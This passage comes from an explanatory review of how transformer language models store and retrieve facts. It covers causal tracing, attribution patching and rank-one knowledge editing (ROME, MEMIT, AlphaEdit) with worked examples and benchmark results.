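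A small effect from removing a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues also ask whether responsibility for an answer belongs to the layer that normally produces it or to the layers that compensate when that layer is removed. They measured effects at the last token of the prompt, so their results are more direct evidence about how the model extracts an answer than about MLP lookups at the subject. A later layer may also make up for lost logits without holding a second copy of the fact.

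### Estimating the effects with gradients

Activation patching is slow. The nine-token Space Needle prompt passes through 48 layers in GPT-2 XL, which gives 432 vectors to restore. With ten samples of noise, one fact takes 4,320 runs, and testing MLP and attention outputs separately takes more. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) write that an exhaustive search may take too much compute to be practical for the largest models.

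Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with an estimate. Let a be an activation, δ the change that patching would make to it, and M the score, such as a logit difference. Activation patching measures the true effect:

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Attribution patching instead uses the gradient, ∇M(a), which gives the rate at which the score changes as each number in a changes:

estimated Δ = ∇M(a) · δ

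A single backward pass gives the gradient for every activation. The estimate would be exact if the score changed linearly as the activation moved from a to a + δ, but the change is usually nonlinear. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the resulting error into a main quadratic term, ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, and a smaller remainder. Its proposed correction computes the quadratic term without building all of H.

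The estimate's accuracy varies a lot. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the estimates explained 27 percent of the variance in true patching effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. In one case, the true effect leveled off as the activation moved toward its corrupted value, which the straight-line estimate could not capture. In a robot-control model, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and true effects (r = 0.089). When directions in the instructions were changed, the estimate was strongly positive but the true effect was negative.

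Neither comparison concerned factual recall, but such errors would matter there. Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which attribution patching gives false negatives, missing components that have real effects. They proposed a corrected version, AtP*, and a method for bounding the probability that some false negatives remain. Such a bound is useful to anyone trying to remove a fact completely. Meng and colleagues also tried integrated gradients, a related method that averages gradients over many steps. Its maps were scattered and showed neither the last subject token nor the middle MLP layers as important. They therefore preferred causal tracing, though its clearer maps are not necessarily more accurate.

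### Commonsense statements

Encyclopedic facts usually have one subject that largely determines the answer, but common-sense statements less often do. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-2 XL to judge whether statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" were plausible. Without further training, the model was right about 51 percent of the time on one dataset, no better than guessing, and the causal traces showed no clear pattern. After fine-tuning, it was right 77 percent of the time and clear patterns appeared, peaking in earlier MLP layers than those for encyclopedic facts. Corrupting the subject, verb or object produced strong effects at whichever part was corrupted.

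Gupta and colleagues conclude that tracing needs a model that performs the task well. That is reasonable, since a model that guesses has no correct answer for tracing to disrupt. But fine-tuning changed the weights, so the clear patterns may reflect what the model learned during fine-tuning and may be little evidence of where it had stored any common sense before.

They also traced a model after editing it to correct its mistakes. The edit targeted the last token of the verb. On the corrected statements, the average indirect effect at that token was 0.468, compared with 0.200 in a model they had repaired by fine-tuning. The comparison shows that tracing responded to an edit whose location they knew, but only for the token, which is easier to identify than the layer.

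### Newer models

Meng and colleagues found the original pattern of strong MLP effects at the last subject token in several relatives of GPT-2, ranging from 334 million to 20 billion parameters, although the effects peaked at different layers. In GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the earliest attention layers also had noticeable effects at that token. Their follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), suggests that attention in GPT-J combines the pieces of the subject's name there. Freezing the attention layers did not shift the curve of effects, so the researchers concluded that attention was not decisive for recalling the fact.

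*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on 17 models. GPT-2 XL and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 showed strong effects in early MLP layers. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the early attention layers had the strongest effects. Yet when Choe and colleagues put the corrupted attention outputs back, the effect of restoration hardly fell.

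They decided that this test had failed to suppress attention properly, so they tried a harsher one. They set the outputs of five consecutive attention or MLP layers to zero at the last subject token and counted how many of the 50 top-ranked tokens were related to the subject. The results again pointed to attention in the Qwen-based models. But if those layers assemble the name, as the earlier group suggested for GPT-J, switching them off would make the model lose related words regardless of where it stores the facts. The results are good evidence that the traced pattern differs between model families, but weaker evidence that Qwen stores facts in attention weights.

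In mixture-of-experts models, researchers can also search among experts, the parallel MLP blocks within a layer. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, traced CounterFact facts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B. They added noise to the subject but restored outputs only at the last token of the prompt, so they did not test the claim about the subject's last token. In Qwen3, restoring the combined output of the experts in layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90 on average. One expert out of 128 accounted for about half of the gain. Substituting that expert's contribution from a different fact gave no benefit, so not just any clean-looking activation would have helped.

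In Mixtral, the expert Lu and colleagues selected at layer 19 did worse than the other experts active in that layer. The effect came from the pair of experts the model had used together. Even in Qwen3, restoring the selected expert never made the right answer the model's first choice. Lu and colleagues say these effects do not identify where either model stores its knowledge.

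## A layer as an associative memory, and rank-one editing

To go from causal tracing to editing weights, Meng and colleagues treated an MLP layer as a key-value memory, in which one vector (the key) retrieves another (the value). If the key represents the Space Needle and the value represents what the model has memorized about it, changing a fact means changing the value that the key retrieves.

### One key and one value per neuron

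The key-value view began with single neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the output of an MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the incoming vector, kᵢ is neuron i's vector in the first matrix, vᵢ is its vector in the second, and f sets negative numbers to zero. The more closely x matches kᵢ, the more of vᵢ the neuron adds to the output.

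To find out what the keys respond to, they used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They sampled ten neurons per layer, retrieved the 25 passages that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns that recurred in at least three of the passages. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. The passages for lower-layer neurons often shared a last word, such as "substitutes", while those for upper-layer neurons more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

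The evidence about values was weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and compared its top token with the word that came next in the passage that most activated its neuron. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In later layers the match rate rose to only about 3.5 percent, though this is still far more than the 0.0004 percent expected by chance. The low rate in the early layers may again reflect the limits of decoding with the unembedding matrix.

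Single neurons rarely determined a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its neurons. A layer could therefore contribute "Seattle" without any neuron that stands for Seattle.

### One memory per layer

Meng and colleagues instead treated the whole list of neuron activations as a single key. Their key k is the list of activations at the last token of the subject, W is the matrix W_proj, and the value is the layer's output, v = Wk. Benz and colleagues point out that a layer then has infinitely many possible keys, since any list of activations can be one.

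A matrix used in this way is a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. Suppose a memory has to store many pairs of keys and values. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and the values as the columns of V. The memory needs a matrix W for which WK is as close as possible to V. If the keys are all perpendicular to one another, W can return every value exactly. When keys overlap, retrieving one value may also bring back parts of others, and the best W is the one with the smallest total squared error, ‖WK − V‖². That W satisfies

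WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

The matrix C summarizes which directions the keys point in, and how often and how strongly. ROME starts from the assumption that a language model's W satisfies this equation, although nobody trains a language model on a list of keys and values.

### Deriving the edit

ROME looks for a new matrix W' that returns the new value v for the key k and otherwise disturbs the old pairs as little as possible. In other words, it minimizes ‖W'K − V‖² subject to W'k = v. The standard method for such problems introduces an unknown vector L, called a Lagrange multiplier, and looks for the point where the derivative of this expression with respect to W' is zero:

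½‖W'K − V‖² − Lᵀ(W'k − v)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

W'C = VKᵀ + Lkᵀ

Subtracting WC = VKᵀ removes the old values:

(W' − W)C = Lkᵀ

W' = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Putting this into the condition W'k = v then gives L:

L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The update is a column, L, multiplied by a row, (C⁻¹k)ᵀ. A matrix of this form has rank one, which gives the method its name. The update can change every entry of W, but for any other key q, the layer's output changes only by L times the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀq. All the side effects therefore lie along L, and their size depends on how much q overlaps with C⁻¹k.

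Since V has dropped out, an editor needs only C, not a list of the facts the layer already stores. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles. They used every token in the text, not just the names of subjects.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose a layer has two neurons and two outputs, and W is the identity matrix, so the layer returns each key unchanged. The key (1, 0) has occurred four times and the key (0, 1) once, so C is a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. The layer now returns (1, 1) for the key k = (1, 1), and the edit must change that output to v = (2, 1).

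Then C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1), and (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The missing part of the output is v − Wk = (1, 0), so L = (1, 0) / 1.25 = (0.8, 0). Multiplying L by the row (0.25, 1) gives the update:

[[0.2, 0.8], [0, 0]]

The edited layer returns (2, 1) for the key (1, 1), as required. The edit also raises the first output by 0.2 for the frequent key (1, 0) and by 0.8 for the rare key (0, 1). If C were the identity matrix, both increases would be 0.5. Accounting for frequency shifts most of the error to the rare key. Weighted by how often each key occurred, the total squared error is 4 × 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.80, compared with 4 × 0.5² + 0.5² = 1.25 with the identity matrix.

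This is a good tradeoff if rare keys matter less. But someone who asks about an obscure subject may get a wrong answer because the edit protected common text instead of that subject.

### Choosing the key and the value

The derivation takes k and v as given. To find k for the Space Needle, Meng and colleagues run the model on several texts that end with "Space Needle", each starting with a different snippet of random text. They then average the neuron activations at the last token of the name in the chosen layer, which is layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. (The number of snippets is 50 in the paper's main text but 20 in its appendix.) Averaging makes the key depend less on the text before the name. Without the snippets, ROME's combined score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

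To find v, they leave the weights alone and search for a vector z that would produce the new answer if it replaced the layer's output at that token. They start from the model's own output and adjust z by gradient descent, for up to 20 steps, to reduce

−log P(new object | prompt) + KL(edited ‖ original)

They average the first term over prompts with different snippets, and it is small when the new object is very likely. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the model's predictions with and without z for the prompt "Space Needle is a". Even after an edit that makes the model place the Space Needle in London, the model should still complete that prompt with something like "tower".

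This term guards against what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, but it doesn't always prevent it. After they used ROME to change the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft in a model, one text the edited model generated described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

### How ROME compared with earlier methods

In 2022 the main alternatives to ROME were fine-tuning and hypernetworks, which are separate networks that generate weight changes. On the zsRE benchmark, ROME installed 99.8 percent of the requested answers in GPT-2 XL, compared with 99.6 percent for fine-tuning one layer and 99.4 percent for MEND, a hypernetwork that Meng and colleagues had trained on zsRE. On paraphrases, MEND scored 99.3 percent and another hypernetwork trained on zsRE scored 90.0 percent, both higher than ROME.

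CounterFact separated the methods more clearly. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which GPT-2 XL gave the wanted object a higher probability than the other one. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three percentages, so one low percentage lowers it sharply.

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighborhood | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
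| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning spread the new answer to other subjects, while constrained fine-tuning often left the old answer in place when the prompt was paraphrased. After training on CounterFact, MEND made nearly every edit but also corrupted the answers for nearly all related subjects. Only ROME did well at making the edit, extending it to paraphrases, and preserving the answers for other subjects.

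These percentages don't measure how strongly the model favored the new object. After a ROME edit, the new object's probability was on average 97.9 percentage points higher than the old one's on the edited prompt, but only 62.7 points higher on paraphrases. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited by ROME and by limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but tended to find it less fluent.

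### Why one edit could break a model

By early 2024, several groups had found that a single ROME edit could occasionally make a model repeat one word endlessly and fail at unrelated tasks. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found the cause in the released code. The published formula uses the averaged key k throughout. The code used k in some places and k₀, the key from the prompt without any snippets, in others:

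update = (v − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk₀)

The mistake does little harm when k₀ and k are similar, but if they differ enough, the denominator can come close to zero, which makes the update very large. In the two-neuron example, if k₀ is (1, −0.2), the denominator falls from 1.25 to 0.05, and the output for the rare key (0, 1) changes by (20, 24) instead of (0.8, 0).

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that nearly all the harmful edits in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J concerned a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token cannot attend to any other token, and its activations are quite unlike those at later positions. Adding snippets moves the subject away from the start, so k is normal while k₀ is not. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for these edits and 9.60 for ordinary ones.

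The damage shows up in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The worst of these edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 69 to about 26,000. Benz and colleagues later reproduced the effect with a new edit, which moved China to Antarctica in the prompt "China is located on the continent of" and raised perplexity fiftyfold. Edits to "Sri Lanka", which has more than one token, and to "Germany" in the middle of a prompt did not cause this damage. Llama and Mistral models were mostly unaffected because they place a special token before the text, but Yang and colleagues found that they also collapsed without it.

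The repair is to use the averaged key everywhere, which reduced the worst perplexity in the formerly harmful cases to 71. But only 5.2 percent of those edits succeeded in GPT-2 XL, because the test prompts still began with the subject and so produced the abnormal key. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of the test prompts, success rose to 100 percent on the edited prompt but reached only 16.9 percent on paraphrases. The model could retrieve the new value only when the prompt produced a key close to the one used in the edit.

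The bug also explains much of ROME's poor record with repeated edits. When Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 edits to GPT-J one after another, the combined score was 57.5 with the original code and 80.2 with the repaired code. Repeated edits still did some damage with the repaired code. Neighborhood prompts succeeded 80.6 percent of the time when the researchers tested each edit on a fresh copy of the model, but only 59.5 percent after all 5,000 edits had accumulated in one model.

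### Spreading thousands of edits over several layers

MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) extends ROME to many edits at once. Put the new keys side by side in a matrix K₁ and the new values in V₁, and let R = V₁ − WK₁ be the part of each new value that the layer doesn't yet produce. The update to one layer is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new key to return exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT minimizes the sum of the errors on new and old pairs. In the two-neuron example, MEMIT's update is [[0.11, 0.44], [0, 0]]. The key (1, 1) then returns about (1.56, 1) instead of (2, 1), but the outputs for the old keys change less than under ROME. In practice, MEMIT weights the old keys by multiplying their average contribution by a number, typically 15,000.

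MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, the range that causal tracing had identified. For each fact, it first finds a target vector that would produce the new answer if it replaced the residual stream at the last subject token after layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the current vector and the target. Changing layer 3 alters the inputs to the later layers, so MEMIT recomputes the activations before editing layer 4 to close a fifth of the remaining gap. It repeats this for each layer until layer 8 closes what is left.

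*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports inserting 10,000 CounterFact edits into GPT-J. The new object was more probable than the old one in 98.9 percent of edited prompts and 88.6 percent of paraphrases. Neighborhood success fell from 83.5 percent before editing to 73.7 percent after. ROME, applied one edit at a time, scored about 50 percent on all three measures, roughly the same as choosing between the two objects at random.

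Part of that gap probably came from the bug in ROME's code, which nobody had yet found. With the bug fixed, ROME's combined score after 5,000 successive edits is 80.2, not far below MEMIT's 85.8 after 10,000 simultaneous edits, although the tests differ. ROME generalized slightly better than MEMIT with only a few edits, perhaps because it requires the edited layer to output the new value exactly.

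MEMIT is less dependable when edits are made one at a time, as they would be to keep a model up to date. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested it with 2,000 successive edits to GPT-J. The model forgot just over a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME, but its answers about neighboring subjects steadily got worse.

### Keeping edits away from preserved knowledge

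Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the trade-off between new and old pairs with a restriction on where the update can act. Let K₀ contain the keys of the knowledge to preserve. AlphaEdit builds a matrix P that removes from the update everything that would affect those keys. In exact arithmetic,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

so the layer's output for every preserved key stays the same. P keeps only the null space, the directions that none of the preserved keys use. When edits arrive in batches, a further term discourages changes to facts inserted earlier.

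If the two-neuron layer had only used the key (1, 0), the direction (0, 1) would be free, and the update [[0, 1], [0, 0]] would produce the new value without affecting the old key. (This leaves out a term that AlphaEdit uses to keep updates small.) But in the original example, the layer had also used (0, 1), so no direction is free and an exact projection would allow no edit.

Real layers have the same problem, since hardly any direction is completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ, which measures how much the preserved keys use it, is below 0.01. This makes the protection approximate, and it covers only the facts sampled to build K₀, typically 100,000 from Wikipedia.

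Even so, the method held up much better than MEMIT when Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100.

| Model and method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion), no edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3, MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J, no edit | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
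| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

Neighborhood success in Llama 3 still fell by more than 20 points. The proof that preserved knowledge stays intact holds for keys that the projection removes exactly, but not for other facts the model stores about similar subjects.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, closely reproduced these three measures, but not the reported figures for the consistency of generated text. The method's advantage was uneven on newer models. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, neighborhood success dropped from 85.1 to 60.0 percent. When they edited up to 10,000 facts, performance was stable to 3,000 edits, the original study's maximum, and deteriorated after about 5,000. Heavy editing also made models worse at general tasks and changed how they refused unsafe requests, which the usual editing scores don't measure.

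### What a successful insertion shows

ROME and MEMIT show that middle MLP layers can hold new facts in a form that the rest of the model can use. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond, which the edit had not mentioned. A change that only made the model repeat "Scotland" would not explain this.

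An edit can still install something cruder than an ordinary fact. A token cannot attend to later tokens, so the key at "Needle" is the same whether the next words are "is in" or "is not in". Any difference has to come from later processing, but ROME's search for v rewards only the new answer to the positive prompt. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* tested nine locate-then-edit methods on such negations. After MEMIT edits to Llama 3, the model gave the new object for 98.2 percent of ordinary CounterFact prompts and for 69.4 percent of the same prompts with "not" added. On another dataset the figures were 77.5 and 6.2 percent, so the failure is not universal. Some of it may also come from trouble the model had with negation before the edits.

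Successfully inserting a new fact is much weaker evidence about where the original was stored. Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL and found that it worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, with generalization peaking at layer 18. They took this agreement with causal tracing as confirmation that the model stores facts there. But ROME's calculation doesn't use the old object. It chooses v to make the new object likely, and the update adds the difference between v and the layer's current output, whether or not that output contained the old answer.

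Suppose layer 10 adds 3 to the logit for "Ankara", and an edit at layer 18 adds 6 to the logit for "Glasgow". The model now answers "Glasgow", although the weights that produced "Ankara" are unchanged. A rank-one edit also has nearly the same effect as patching a single direction in the activations, and such a patch can change an answer through a pathway the model did not previously use.

ROME's results on zsRE support the same conclusion. Before editing, GPT-2 XL answered only 22.2 percent of the questions correctly. It may have stored a wrong answer to some of the others, but it probably stored no particular answer to many of them. ROME still succeeded on 99.8 percent of all the questions, editing the same layer every time.

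## Storing, carrying and reading out a fact

ROME's results show that an editor can write a fact somewhere other than where the model stored it. Someone who asks where a fact is could mean where the model stores it, carries it or reads it out, or where an editor can write it.

| What "where the fact is" can mean | In the Space Needle example | How researchers look for it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights that hold it | The matrices that lead from the tower's name to "Seattle" | Swapping or removing weights |
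| The activations that carry it | The vector at "le", once it contains information about Seattle | Probes and causal tracing |
| The components that extract it | The attention heads that bring "Seattle" from "le" to the end of the prompt | Blocking attention, or splitting a logit into its parts |
| The places where an editor could write it | Any layer where a weight change makes the model answer "London" | Editing the layer and scoring the output |

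Evidence about how a model stores, carries or reads out a fact is often of little help in understanding the other two. Causal tracing, for example, finds activations that carry a fact, not the weights that supplied it. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, support the doubts of Hase and colleagues about treating a successful edit as evidence of location. They searched for the best change to a model's representations at a given location. Even at randomly chosen locations, the best change could work as well as retraining the whole model, so a successful edit at a location was little or no evidence that the location encoded the behavior.

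*Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* distinguishes storing a fact from extracting it. A model fine-tuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can answer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. In the paper's framework, "informative" components store the new fact as weight changes, and "extractive" components before and after them query and process it.

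### Joining the subject's tokens

Before a model can retrieve anything about Michael Jordan, it has to combine the two tokens of the name. "Jordan" could refer to a country or to many other people, so attention has to bring information from "Michael" to the "Jordan" token.

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied this process in Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", each preceded by an example about golf. The prompts covered 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and included only those for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 percent. This threshold helped to exclude lucky guesses, since a model guessing at random among three sports would be right about a third of the time.

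The team, from Google DeepMind, then removed parts of the model to find out which ones it needed. Attention at the name mattered mainly in the first two layers (0 and 1). Replacing the attention outputs of all later layers with their averages reduced accuracy only slightly. For two-token names, the researchers also fixed the attention weights, so that the model combined the tokens by adding a vector for the first name to one for the last name. This reduced accuracy only a little more. The resulting vector identified the athlete, but a linear probe could not yet reliably recover the sport from it.

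The golf example might have prompted the model to look up a sport. To check, the researchers ran the model on the names alone. They could still read the sport from the activations almost as well, so the model seems to retrieve the sport whenever it processes the name, whatever the question.

Early attention may do the same job in the Qwen-based models that Choe and colleagues traced, where its effect was concentrated in the fourth layer.

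### The lookup stage

To follow the sport through the network, the Google DeepMind team built a linear probe that needed no training. They found an attention head in layer 16 that often attends from the end of the prompt to the athlete's name and pushes the logits toward the right sport, then combined its weights with the unembedding vectors for the three sports. When they applied the probe to the vector at the name and discarded everything the model does from layer 16 onward, accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 percent.

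The same probe could read the sport from much earlier layers. It was right about 90 percent of the time by layer 6, and its accuracy leveled off around layer 8. The researchers then removed the text before the name and the attention layers after layer 1, which left a stack of MLP layers to do the lookup. Layers 2 to 6 were enough for 85 percent accuracy, and adding more layers raised it to as much as 94 percent.

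How these layers turn a name into a sport remained largely unexplained. One hypothesis was that the first few layers convert each name into a distinctive code that contains no information about the sport, and the rest look up the code in a table. If so, a probe for the sport should do no better than chance in the first few layers, but its accuracy improved steadily through them. The researchers also could not assign the lookup to particular neurons or to a single layer. Nanda and colleagues suspect that memorized facts offer little structure to discover, since knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone learn that George Brett plays baseball. Their data were also consistent with many explanations, because they had 1,500 facts with which to explain the behavior of about 50,000 neurons.

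*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider range of facts. Mor Geva had also led the earlier work on MLP layers as key-value memories. The researchers used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, and a similar number for GPT-J. They applied the unembedding matrix to the vector at the last subject token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The researchers then calculated an attributes rate, the share of these tokens that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words.

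The attributes rate rose through the layers to almost 50 percent. The average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL had a rate of only 4.1 percent, so most of the related words must come from later processing. To find their source, the researchers set the outputs of ten consecutive MLP or attention layers to zero at the last subject token. Removing early MLP layers cut the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88 percent, while removing attention layers cut it by less than 30 percent.

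Geva and colleagues concluded that the early MLP layers store factual associations, as well as the middle layers that Meng and colleagues had emphasized. The experiment is good evidence that enrichment depends on these layers, but weaker evidence that each one stores facts, because some may prepare the subject's representation so that a later layer can retrieve the attributes. The rate also counts any word associated with the subject, whether or not it answers the question.

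A model may also recall a fact that a linear probe fails to find in its activations. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) covers 70 relations in eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. In one example, a model learns to associate Paris with "crab" and is then tested on whether it also associates Munich with "crab". Such generalization depended more on whether a linear method could read the relevant facts before this training than on whether the model could recall them.

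### The extraction stage

By the end of the lookup stage, the vector at "le" may carry information about Seattle, towers and the 1962 World's Fair. The model still has to move the requested attribute to the end of the prompt. To find out when this happens, Geva and colleagues used attention knockout. They set the attention score between two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero and stops information from passing directly between those positions in that layer.

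Causal tracing tests which activations can restore an answer. Attention knockout instead tests where information has to travel. In prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", Geva and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to either the subject or the other words, over windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, reduced the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 percent. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced it by up to 60 percent. The relation mattered in earlier layers than the subject, so the last token seems to learn what the question is before it collects the answer. (Information could also have reached the last token indirectly, through other tokens in earlier layers, which is one reason the researchers blocked several layers together.)

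They then examined what attention adds at the last token. They counted an extraction whenever the top-scoring token in an attention layer's output matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer extracted the answer for 68.2 percent of prompts, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP layers. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention figure to 30.2 percent. When attention extracted the answer, that answer ranked on average only about 1,000th in the subject's own vector, out of some 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Attention therefore did more than copy the subject's most prominent attribute.

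Some attention heads may also hold facts. Geva and colleagues multiplied the embedding matrix by each head's weights to see which output tokens the head associates with each input token. For 30.2 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, they found a head that mapped one of the subject's tokens to the right answer. In GPT-2 XL these mappings involved 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network. The analysis is approximate because it uses the original token embeddings, while a head in the running model receives vectors that earlier layers have changed. Still, it suggests that an editor who searches only the MLP layers may miss some of the weights that hold a fact.

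Nearly a third of GPT-2 XL's answers had no extraction by attention under this definition, possibly because several components each contribute a little. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that small contributions add up in this way in Pythia 2.8B. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For each attention head, they calculated how much it added directly to the logit for the right answer, then divided that contribution among the tokens the head attended to.

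They labeled a head a subject head if, on average, its contribution from the subject's tokens was more than ten times that from the relation's tokens. Relation heads had the opposite pattern, and mixed heads fell in between.

| Component | What it adds for the Colosseum prompt |
|---|---|
| Subject heads | Attributes of the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome" |
| Relation heads | Many countries, including "Italy" and "Spain" |
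| Mixed heads | Some of both, usually with a preference for "Italy" |
| MLP layers at the last token | Many countries, with no special preference for "Italy" |

Suppose that subject heads add 3 to the logits for "Italy" and "Rome", and relation heads add 3 to those for "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then totals 6, while "Rome" and "Spain" get 3 each. If these were the only possible answers, the softmax would give "Italy" a probability of about 0.91, although neither group of heads could have chosen it alone. The model's actual rankings fit this account, with "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third.

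Subject heads often promote attributes other than the one requested. One still promoted "basketball" when the prompt was "Michael Jordan is from the country of". This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of Geva and colleagues' account, in which the last token uses the relation to select the requested attribute. Both descriptions could be partly right, since the relation sometimes affects where subject heads attend. The relation can also favor an answer by promoting every country, regardless of the subject.

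Chughtai and colleagues also offer a partial explanation for why editing a fact may not change its reverse. The heads they found take information from "Colosseum" and produce "Italy". Strengthening that pathway does not help the model answer a prompt that begins with Italy and asks for one of its landmarks.

They don't report how much each mechanism contributes to recall overall, and they describe their boundaries between types of head as somewhat arbitrary. The dataset was also small, mostly because they wanted simple facts with one clear answer. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

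### Tracing the layers a fact needs

Even if the lookup happens mainly at the subject, a particular fact may not need every layer there. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for a small set of layers, which they call a path, that could process the subject and still produce the right answer. They studied Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, they selected 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly with a single token.

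One of their examples is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German". First they use an operation called lock, which copies the vectors at the subject's tokens from one layer into every later layer. Later layers can no longer change the subject's representation, but other tokens can still attend to it. They apply the lock at the embeddings, then at each layer in turn, until the locked model answers "German". This happens at layer 9, so the subject needs no more processing after that.

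To find out which layers before that point are necessary, they run the model on a matching prompt about Bill Gates, which leads to "English". They then use a second operation, called isolate, which passes Merkel's embedding straight to the first layer in a proposed path and each path layer's output straight to the next layer in the path. At the skipped layers, it inserts the activations from the Gates prompt, so those layers can't pass information about Merkel to the rest of the text.

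The search tries the largest possible jump first. In the example, the jump from the embedding to layer 5 fails because it gives "English". A jump to layer 4 preserves "German", and the next successful jump goes from layer 4 to layer 8. The search continues until the subject's representation is sufficient when locked.

The researchers then let the search continue into deeper layers to look for alternative paths. The table gives averages. Layers are counted from 0, and path lengths count the embedding as a step.

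| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer at which the main path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Steps in the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
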